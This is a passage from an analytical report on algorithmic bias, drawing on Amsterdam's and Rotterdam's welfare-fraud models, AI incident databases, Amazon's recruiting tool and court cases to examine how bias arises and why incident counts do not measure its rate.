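The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the city's documents give April as the start. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now affected the applicants.

| Stage | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
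| Reweighted model, test | About equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

Accounts conflict on how useful the model was. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. In its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The journalists' account is more credible because Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, while the city's summary gives no figures. The city called its analysis of bias inconclusive.

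In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April. Members of the project team had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

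Bias remained in the process after the pilot stopped, because screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications.

### Why did the bias reverse?

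The unusual mix of cases in the training data probably explains some of the excess flags. Suppose a model flags half of the applications that merit investigation and a fifth of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications merit investigation, it makes 250 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 29% of its flags are wrong. If only 70 of the 1,000 merit investigation, the same model makes 35 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so 84% of its flags are wrong.

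Lighthouse Reports concluded from the many false positives that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. The city could easily have raised it. But a threshold that is too low for everyone does not explain why the gaps between groups changed direction. Nobody has established why they did.

Reweighting is an obvious possible cause of the reversal by nationality. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, a decision tree model had almost no gap between groups until reweighting created one of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. But that gap appeared in testing, whereas Amsterdam's tests showed that the correction had worked. Reweighting also cannot easily explain the reversal by sex. The weights depended on nationality and the label, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in testing, but women more often in the pilot. Something besides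 the weights must have changed, or the result was partly due to chance.

The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the test, which used applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff may also have judged the applications differently. A flag counts as wrong only when a member of staff decides that the application did not merit investigation. If staff in the pilot cleared women more readily than the experts in the test did, the model would appear to make more mistakes about women. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

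Chance is a serious rival explanation because 1,600 applications is a small sample for this purpose. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 122 of 800 women and 100 of 800 men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. If the counts were 195 and 160, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce one at least that large about one time in 28. The percentage difference is therefore hard to interpret without the number of people wrongly flagged in each group.

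The analysis also divided the applicants in eight different ways, which increases the risk that at least one gap is due to chance. Several gaps reversed together, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups didn't overlap. For example, most people without a Western nationality also lack a Dutch one, so the same few applicants could affect both comparisons.

A larger study shows that bias can change in use for reasons other than chance. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined a hiring service run by the city of Barcelona, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted narrowed from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points, so an audit in 2017 would have found a gap five times as large as one in 2022. Random variation is an unlikely cause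 because the data cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. But the applicants, the staff's habits and the platform could all have changed, and the figures do not show which of these narrowed the gap.

### Relying on the city to run the tests

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the records of individual applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data. For each group, the officials returned the total number of people the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, cleared correctly and cleared wrongly. They provided these totals for the training, test and pilot data, and for the model before and after reweighting.

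This arrangement let outsiders choose the questions and calculate measures that the city had not used, which is how they discovered the growing gap for parents. But they could not check the underlying records, so they had to trust the city to run the code properly and report the results honestly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

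Ordinary errors are a more realistic worry than fabrication. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall findings were the same. Small discrepancies matter more here because the pilot's gaps may be based on a few dozen people.

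Totals for one characteristic at a time also cannot confirm or rule out de Zwart's concern about women with a migration background, because they can hide gaps in smaller groups, as the pooled figures at pymetrics did. The journalists would have had to ask the city for a separate count for each combination of characteristics.

### Rotterdam's model and its missing outcomes

In an earlier investigation, journalists obtained Rotterdam's welfare model, but the city withheld the kind of outcome figures that Amsterdam later provided. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used the model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their supposed risk of fraud. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' opinions. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year.

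Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in a file of charts it sent. After taking legal advice, the journalists kept the data for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

Rotterdam's code included a test for bias that the city never ran. However, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an official said the city had run similar tests and found that some groups were overrepresented among people with high scores. The city removed some proxies but kept using the model until 2021. In September 2023, the City of Rotterdam (2023) told its council that it was not working on a new version.

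Because they had the model, the journalists could run a paired test on the training records of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, scoring each person once as a man and once as a woman. Changing only the recorded sex moved a typical 30-year-old man 4,542 places closer to the top of the city's list. They also compared real groups in the data. Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as other people to get a high-risk score, and people who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely as those who had.

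The training data contained only 52 people under 27, although about 880 would have matched their share of welfare recipients. Yet age influenced the scores more than anything else, and being young raised them most.

Rotterdam did not disclose how often investigators had found fraud in each group, so the journalists could not calculate false positive or false discovery rates. They could still show whom the model treated as suspicious and which details changed a score. They also had to use the training data, which did not represent everyone on welfare. Their results do not show whether the bias grew, shrank or reversed during the four years of use.

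van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the problem before launch by reading the list of inputs. The list included the number of children, the age at which a mother first gave birth and the length of a person's current relationship. The researchers link these to a long history of suspicion towards single and migrant mothers in Dutch welfare policy. Such a review is cheap and needs no outcome data, and it would probably have raised the alarm in Rotterdam. It would have been less useful in Amsterdam, where the designers had removed sex, age and nationality from the inputs and the first test still found a bias against migrants and men.

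## What can documented cases show about how bias arises?

Few AI systems get the scrutiny that journalists gave the welfare models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. The public usually learns about the others from news stories, court filings and published tests, and incident databases have collected thousands of these. Such cases can show whom a system harmed, what people and institutions did, and how a bias may have arisen, but they seldom prove the cause because reporters rarely see the training data, the model or the scores. Better evidence about causes usually comes from cases where someone ran a careful test or had the power to demand records.

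### How three databases collect and merge cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. They define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so the harm need not be proven (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The editors keep a separate list of "issues", which are harms that have not yet happened or become known.

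People also review the entries in AIAAIC, which covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to group news stories into events, including hazards, which are situations that could plausibly lead to harm.

In March 2025 the AI Incident Database held 962 incidents based on 4,743 reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor include many of the same events, so adding up their totals would count those events more than once. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled all three in September 2026 and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

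To get these figures, the team had to decide which records described the same event. They first joined records that shared a news article or a database number. An AI model then removed OECD events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Next, the team grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days, and the model judged which ones described the same event. A later lawsuit or fine did not count as a new incident. The model kept doubtful matches separate to avoid losing incidents, even though this could leave duplicates.

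Rules like these leave some cases unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and that the harm has no clear end, since many children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database counts the scandal as one incident, although each family could count as its own. A translation tool that makes the same sexist mistake for thousands of users poses a similar problem. For such repeats, the editors proposed recording "variants" of a known incident.

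### From a published report to a coded record

Allmendinger and colleagues publish several of their records in full, including one about speech recognition. In March 2020, Stanford researchers reported a test of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Each system transcribed 19.8 hours of interviews with Black and White speakers matched by age and gender. On average, the systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers.

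The researchers also looked for the cause of the gap. A speech recognizer identifies sounds and judges which words are likely to follow one another, so the gap could have come from differences in pronunciation or in vocabulary and grammar. It was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the acoustic models, the parts of the systems that process sound.

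For the corpus, an AI model (Claude Opus 5.5) read each database entry and its linked articles, then answered a fixed set of questions. It had to support each answer with an exact quotation.

| Question | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| What kind of risk was it? | Unequal performance across groups |
| Who bore the harm? | A group of people |
| What type of harm was it? | Harm to human or fundamental rights |
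| Where did the harm arise? | In the system's capabilities |
| Who provided the system? | Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft |
| Who deployed it? | Stanford researchers |

These answers record that the system was biased but not how the bias arose. The label "capabilities" distinguishes faults in a system from problems in how people use it and from its wider effects on society, so it would fit a fault in almost any part of the software, including the acoustic models. The researchers are listed as deployers because the coding rules count anyone who tests a product already on the market as a deployer. A count of organizations that deploy biased systems would therefore include some of the people who discovered the bias.

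This incident was actually an outside test, as was another in the corpus. In 2018, a researcher ran photographs of basketball players through emotion-reading services from Microsoft and Face++. Both services assigned more negative emotions to Black players. The researcher thought the two services had different mechanisms, and found that Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as White players. The record labels both services as cases of discrimination arising from capabilities. We can learn no more about causes from a case like this than the test itself revealed, and coding the case can leave out some of what the test found.

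A person independently coded 100 of the incidents, and the AI model's answers matched theirs closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. This agreement doesn't show that the articles were accurate. The coding rules count a harm alleged in a lawsuit as a reported harm.

### What patterns emerge from hundreds of records?

Researchers who code many records can compare sectors and look for causes that recur. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, began by asking which incidents concern diversity and inclusion at all. One of them read 551 records from the AI Incident Database and 310 from AIAAIC. The team developed four questions for sorting them:

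1. Did the incident affect people? If not, it is unrelated to diversity.
2. Does the record mention an attribute such as race, age, religion or location? If so, it is related.
3. If not, does it involve bias, unfairness or discrimination? If so, the researchers need more information.
4. If not, does it hint at an attribute, for example through someone's name? If so, they also need more information. Otherwise, it is unrelated.

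| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Related to diversity | 189 (34%) | 144 (46%) |
| More information needed | 80 (15%) | 50 (16%) |
| Unrelated | 282 (51%) | 116 (37%) |
| Incidents involving race | 78 | 62 |
| Incidents involving gender | 60 | 36 |
| Incidents involving age | 24 | 40 |

The share of incidents related to diversity is 39% across both databases. Shams and colleagues put it at almost half in their summary, which is true only of the AIAAIC records. "Related to diversity" is also broader than "biased". The second question, read literally, would include a delivery robot that knocked over an elderly man, even if the robot was equally likely to hit anyone.

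The sorting involved a lot of judgement. A second researcher independently sorted the first 100 records and disagreed with the first researcher on 26. They resolved the disagreements by discussion, and the first researcher then reread all 551 records and changed 45 decisions. The team changed another 17 after consulting outside participants.

Shams and colleagues call their work a first step and say that finding causes needs a separate analysis. One reason is that some records lacked information. For instance, thousands of people disputed the results of an algorithm that rated New York teachers. The researchers could not tell whether the algorithm was unfair, perhaps because it ignored class sizes, or whether the teachers just disagreed with their ratings.

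In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues came closer to studying causes. They took 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because it gathers cases automatically and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers labelled each incident with up to two harms and any "failure modes", the technical or human problems that led to the harm. After practising on a tenth of the incidents, they coded the rest independently and settled their differences by discussion.

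Li and colleagues attributed 25 incidents (5%) to poor-quality training data and 198 (40%) to malicious use, such as making deepfakes. The 5% figure is a poor guide to how often training data causes bias, because most of the incidents were not about bias and the training-data category includes data polluted with bad information as well as socially biased data. Hidden causes are also likely to be underreported, since a journalist can often see that somebody made a deepfake but can hardly ever see a training set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not infer the cause of a harm from the information available.

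The mix of causes also depends on which systems a study includes. Li and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of 639 incident reports about AI of all kinds, in which most harms were not malicious.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred. They could check this for 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents. In 203 of these, a system had discriminated against groups of people or exposed them to toxic content, without causing economic harm. The companies had not named the risk in their filings, either before or after the incident, in 85% of such cases before 2024 and in 3% since then.

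The companies mostly did not disclose AI risks in response to their own incidents. Of 82 discrimination incidents involving a risk the company had not already disclosed in its filings, only one led the company to disclose that risk in the next round. Disclosures of many AI risks rose together after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

These figures show what companies were willing to acknowledge, which sometimes included a possible cause of bias. In August 2018, three months before the date of the basketball record, Microsoft told investors that "Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information." The company evidently knew that data could make its products biased, but this statement does not show that data caused the gap in its emotion-reading service.

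### Arguing from a few chosen cases

Other researchers study a handful of cases closely instead of coding hundreds. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) draws on examples from health care, criminal justice, employment and education, including *Gender Shades* and the 2019 study of the hospital algorithm that used cost as a label for medical need. Malone-Gawu argues that such examples reveal "a recurring sociotechnical pattern" rather than rare malfunctions.

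This dissertation's main evidence comes from interviews with nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems. They attributed bias to historical inequality, design assumptions that leave some people out, and pressure to put speed before ethical reflection. They also described having to justify work on fairness in organizations driven by deadlines and budgets. Interviews are a good way to learn about such pressures, which outsiders cannot see by testing a model. But people who work on AI may not know which pressure produced a particular bias.

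The famous examples are less useful for identifying a shared cause, because their mechanisms differ or remain unknown. Malone-Gawu cites the hospital study as an example of inequitable diagnostic tools, but the algorithm helped choose patients for extra care rather than diagnose them. Its bias came from both the choice of label and historical inequality in spending. A developer who blamed only "biased data" might have collected more records without changing the label. In *Gender Shades*, the researchers could not confirm the cause of the bias.

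Studying only biased systems makes it hard to test any proposed cause. Suppose teams under tight deadlines built 8 of 10 biased systems and 80 of 100 unbiased ones. Tight deadlines were equally common in both groups, so they don't explain the bias, but someone who looked only at the biased systems might conclude that they do. Categorizing thousands of incidents does not solve this problem, because incident databases contain few systems that worked well.

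### How often is the cause known?

Annotators for the AI Incident Database use a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures to record what a system was for, what techniques it used and which technical failures led to the harm. They mark each entry as "known" or "potential" to separate facts from guesses about causes.

A face-matching tool might make more mistakes on older people. An annotator could record unrepresentative data as a known failure if the developer admits that the training photographs included almost nobody over 60, but as a potential one if an outside expert only suspects this from the pattern of errors. Annotators also save the passages they relied on and explain their reasoning, so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade an entry when new facts emerge.

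In 2024, 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents had labels from this taxonomy. Paeth and colleagues do not report how many of the 188 had a known failure, and there seems to be no published figure for bias cases or for incidents in general.

Indirect evidence suggests that few incident records identify a cause. Developers and deployers are the most likely to know what went wrong, and the database's editors have tagged their public responses since 2023. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, only 5.8% of the incidents added between then and March 2025 had such a response, and a response does not have to include a cause. In the study by Shams and colleagues, about 15% of the records had too little information to determine whether the incident concerned diversity, let alone what caused it.

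A known technical failure may still not be the whole cause. The taxonomy does not cover systems that work as their designers intended but harm people because of how an institution uses them. Paeth and colleagues also point out that claiming an AI system caused a harm means claiming the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. In Amsterdam, for example, both the pilot model and the caseworkers it replaced were more likely to wrongly flag women, so some of the women the model flagged might have faced a needless investigation anyway.

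### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants. His five sources, all familiar with the project, spoke anonymously. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) lists the story among the reports that helped prompt new state and city laws on automated decisions.

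According to Dastin's sources, Amazon began work on the tool in 2014. The tool gave applicants between one and five stars. By 2015 the company had realized that it was not treating men and women equally for software jobs and other technical posts. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

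Reuters attributed the bias to the training data. The models had learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, as an invented example shows.

| | Men | Women, equal treatment | Women, unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Hired | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Share hired | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose a model learns to predict which applicants a company hires, and men outnumber women nine to one among the applicants. If the company hires 10% of both men and women, the word "women's" in an application does not help the model predict who gets hired. If the company hires 10% of the men but only 5% of the women, the word predicts rejection. A shortage of women alone would therefore not teach this model to penalize them. It would learn to do so only from a difference in past hiring rates, which might come from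 prejudice or from differences in qualifications.

A model that learns to recognize résumés resembling those of current staff might mark down any word that is rare among those employees, even if the company had treated all its applicants fairly. Pymetrics built its models in roughly this way.

The remedy depends on which account is right. Adding more women's résumés would not help the first model if the labels still recorded biased decisions. Dastin did not report exactly what Amazon's models were predicting, and outsiders could not examine the résumés, the labels or the models to find out. They also could not measure how many stars an applicant lost for using the word "women's", or check whether the tool treated women worse for other kinds of jobs.

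Without records of who got interviews, nobody can tell whether the biased ratings affected anyone's chances of getting a job. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The two accounts may describe the same practice in different words.

The story is still good evidence that the ratings were biased, because several insiders described specific faults and Amazon did not deny them. Auditors can also use it to design a test. They can submit the same résumé to a current screening model with "chess club captain" and with "women's chess club captain", then compare the scores.

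### What cases reveal that audits can miss

An auditor usually has to decide in advance which groups and inputs to compare, but reports from the public can expose problems nobody had thought of. Shams and colleagues mention the dating service Tinder Plus, whose pricing algorithm charged more to users over 30 and to gay and lesbian users aged 18 to 29. An auditor who compared only men with women, or one racial group with another, could have missed both differences. Other entries in the AI Incident Database describe patrol robots that kept homeless people away, a group rarely included in audits of AI systems.

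Cases can also show how bias arises outside the model. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, Rite Aid added low-resolution images to its database of suspects, and one image led to more than 900 alerts in five days. The commission said false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino and Asian customers and for women.

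A test of the same software on clear portraits might have found far fewer mistakes. Rite Aid decided what quality of images to use, and it chose to keep using a system that could produce 900 alerts from one picture. In December 2023 the commission announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

Documented cases also show the consequences for people more clearly than test results do. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families fell into severe financial difficulty or lost their children to foster care. A false positive rate for the benefits system would not measure these harms. The Dutch government eventually resigned over the scandal.

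### When courts and regulators open the records

Regulators and courts can sometimes obtain evidence that news reports lack. Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 US enforcement actions and lawsuits over alleged discrimination by algorithms, in areas including housing, insurance, credit and employment. Government agencies can subpoena data, and people who sue can request it through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial.

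Examining the records does not always confirm the original report. After customers complained that the algorithms behind the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator investigated Apple and the bank that issued the card. For each complaint, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts or missed payments. The regulator also ran a regression analysis of the lending policy, and in 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. An incident database that recorded only the complaints would give the wrong impression.

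Regressions in discrimination cases often control for business factors, so they compare people who are alike in those respects. The result depends on which factors the investigator accepts as legitimate. For example, if the investigator controls for credit scores, the regression cannot detect bias that enters through the scores.

Massachusetts renters sued SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers were more likely to have low credit scores because of historical disadvantage, and that this bias carried over into SafeRent's scores. They also argued that SafeRent's algorithm failed to take proper account of the vouchers, which guarantee that the landlord receives rent.

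SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores applicants with vouchers. At least six of the 15 actions ended in settlements. A settlement can change a system, but it usually leaves open whether the alleged mechanism was the real one. In 2007, for example, the insurer Allstate settled a case about racial differences in its premiums and agreed to adopt a new pricing algorithm. Allstate denied the claims, and the settlement documents do not describe how it would develop the replacement.

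The records may also be incomplete. Chien and colleagues warn that companies sometimes hand over inconsistent information, either because they kept poor records or are withholding something. Allstate did not record the race of its policyholders, so the court could not use the company's files to identify everyone who might have been affected.

Official investigations of transport accidents show what can be learned with fuller access. *From Incidents to Insights* describes a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae used detailed reports by official investigators and identified 24 sources of risk, including technical, organizational and cultural ones. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

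The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* could provide unusually broad evidence about hiring because more than 10,000 businesses use Workday's platform to manage job applications. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. In May 2025 it preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over.

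Neither ruling decided whether the software is biased, and the case was still pending when Chien and colleagues completed their search that month. If the plaintiffs obtain applicants' scores and the employers' decisions, experts could look for gaps between groups at individual employers, as researchers did with the pymetrics records. They could also examine what the models predict and which inputs most affect the scores. Nobody outside Amazon could examine its recruiting tool this way.

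## Why do counts of documented cases not give the rate of bias?

Amazon's recruiting tool is in the AI Incident Database because people who knew about the project talked to Reuters. If they hadn't, the tool would have been just as biased, but the database would have one fewer case. The number of documented cases in a sector depends on how many AI systems are in use there, what share of them is biased, and how often somebody reports a biased one, so the count alone can't give the rate of bias.

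### Six steps from harm to record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps that a harm must pass through to appear in a public incident database. The table applies them to two invented cases. In one, the supermarket's model gives Anna Reed a low score because she is a woman, and she gets a rejection email. In the other, a chatbot's reply insults a user's religion, and the user posts a screenshot.

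| Step | What has to happen | Anna's rejection | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | Anna cannot see that similar men scored higher | The user reads the insult on the screen |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes it as an AI failure | Anna does not know that software scored her | The user knows it came from a chatbot |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The chain may delete its scores | The screenshot is a record |
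| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The chain has little reason to publish its scores | Thousands of people share the screenshot and a journalist writes about it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | There is no report | A contributor submits the article |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A general article about unfair hiring software may describe no specific incident | The article describes a specific alleged harm |

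Anna might suspect that the chain is sexist, but a single rejection looks the same whether or not the model is biased. Only a comparison of many applicants' scores, like the one at pymetrics, could show whether it is biased.

A harm enters the database only if it passes every step, so differences in how often kinds of harm pass each step compound. If 90% of one kind of harm gets through each of the six steps, 53% ends up in the database, while if only half of another kind gets through each step, less than 2% does.

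Mengesha and colleagues think databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. Allmendinger and colleagues give a real example from November 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Bias cases that reach the courts have a moderate chance of inclusion. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has a low chance, because nobody affected can afford to pursue a case and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

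### A tenth of the bias rate, five times the cases

The invented sectors below differ in size, in how common bias is and in how often people report it.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of systems that are biased | 5% | 50% |
| Biased systems | 500 | 500 |
| Share of biased systems that somebody reports | 10% | 2% |
| Documented cases | 50 | 10 |
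| Documented cases per 1,000 systems | 5 | 10 |

Sector A has five times as many cases as sector B, although its systems are a tenth as likely to be biased. Someone with only the case counts would send auditors to the wrong sector.

Part of the problem is a missing denominator, the exposure. Dividing the cases by the number of systems puts the two sectors in the right order, but sector B then looks only twice as bad as sector A, when its bias rate is ten times as high. To get the true rate for sector B, an analyst would also have to divide by the share reported:

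10 cases ÷ 0.02 ÷ 1,000 systems = 50%

Calculating a rate of bias requires the number of biased decisions and the total number of decisions, and analysts rarely know either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that, for most types of AI harm, there are no public data on how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. One record can also cover many instances of harm, as with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

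Insurers may eventually have better figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared incident database from public and private data and work with AI developers to track how much their customers use AI. Analysts would then have both the cases and the amount of use to compare them with. But insurers usually hear about a harm only when somebody makes a claim, and Anna would not know that she had a claim to make.

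### Who finds the cases?

A few people find a large share of the cases. In May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The eight websites that supplied the most reports were all English-language outlets, led by the Guardian. In AIAAIC, 47% of cases came from the United States. Some of that imbalance may be real, since many large AI companies are American, but nobody can tell how much from the counts.

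The database's own staff have described how one editor's interests can shape its contents. Between May and July 2026 the database added 148 incidents, and 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to look more closely at the local press and then work backward to earlier incidents that foreign media had largely ignored. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. Other countries with few records may likewise have many incidents that nobody has looked for.

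Few of the 148 records concern bias. Only one title clearly describes unequal treatment of a group: Meta's AI-assisted layoff process allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees on protected leave. Two other records are about people police reportedly arrested by mistake after using facial recognition, and another is about Eightfold AI's hiring tools, which allegedly scored job applicants in secret. These three cases could involve bias, but their titles do not mention it.

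By contrast, Atherton classifies 27 of the records as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence operations. These harms pass the six steps more easily, because scam victims usually notice the missing money, and people who make fake videos of politicians want the public to see them. The small number of bias records is therefore weak evidence that bias is rare.

New records can also describe old events. One of the two arrests took place in June 2021, so anyone who counted that year's incidents before 2026 would have missed it.

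The number of documented cases also depends on the database. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The amount of news coverage is also a poor guide to how common harm is. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that 57 of the 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database were about AI's effects on workers, and noted that some events, such as the Hollywood strikes, get heavy coverage regardless of the industry's actual exposure to harm.

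Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely report their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents themselves, or fewer than 2%. That figure covers only filings with the US securities regulator, where companies must disclose what matters to investors, so some companies may have acknowledged incidents elsewhere. It also isn't the share of all harms that companies report, because it leaves out harms that never became public.

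### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work with such incomplete data. An analyst starts with a precise "monitoring question" that names who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and what period to cover. In Anna's case, the question might be, "Among women whose job applications British employers scored with software, how many did the employers reject in 2025 because of biased scores?"

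The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, to see whether harm is growing faster than use. Direct measurements are best, but without them the analyst can combine partial sources, such as surveys and company statements, or ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst abstains. Abstaining keeps people from treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

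The method works best for self-driving cars, because US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. The regulator's records contain 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is a rough extrapolation from industry figures, but any total above about 108 million miles would still imply a falling rate.

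Their example about chatbots is less convincing. They estimated that conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

But these two estimates are not independent. To estimate the number of harmful conversations, the team multiplied the total number of relevant conversations by a share derived from figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT. The apparent improvement comes entirely from those figures, which the team also applied to other companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and acknowledge that ChatGPT may not be representative of the other chatbots.

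The team could not determine a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial companies or for deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. An analyst would probably have to abstain on the question about Anna too, because employers do not publish how many applications they score or what the scores are. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports, and that measuring them takes surveys or data from the companies involved.

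### Does reporting stay the same over time?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable reporting bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. In sector B, for example, if the number of biased systems halves from 500 to 250 and people still report 2% of them, the number of cases also halves, from 10 to 5. But if people report 10% of the 250, the number of cases rises to 25, and bias in the sector appears to have more than doubled even though it has halved.

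Drug safety is a good test of this assumption because doctors and patients have reported suspected side effects for decades, and researchers can count how many people take the drugs. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided each year's reports by the number of patients with prescriptions. The rate rose from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018.

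Reports of side effects in Germany doubled without medicines becoming twice as dangerous. The researchers think the most likely cause is an EU rule that required drug companies to forward reports of non-serious side effects, with a transition period that ended in November 2017. Reports of serious side effects stayed at about 3 per 10,000 patients until 2020, so the assumption of stable reporting failed for all reports together but may have held for the serious ones.

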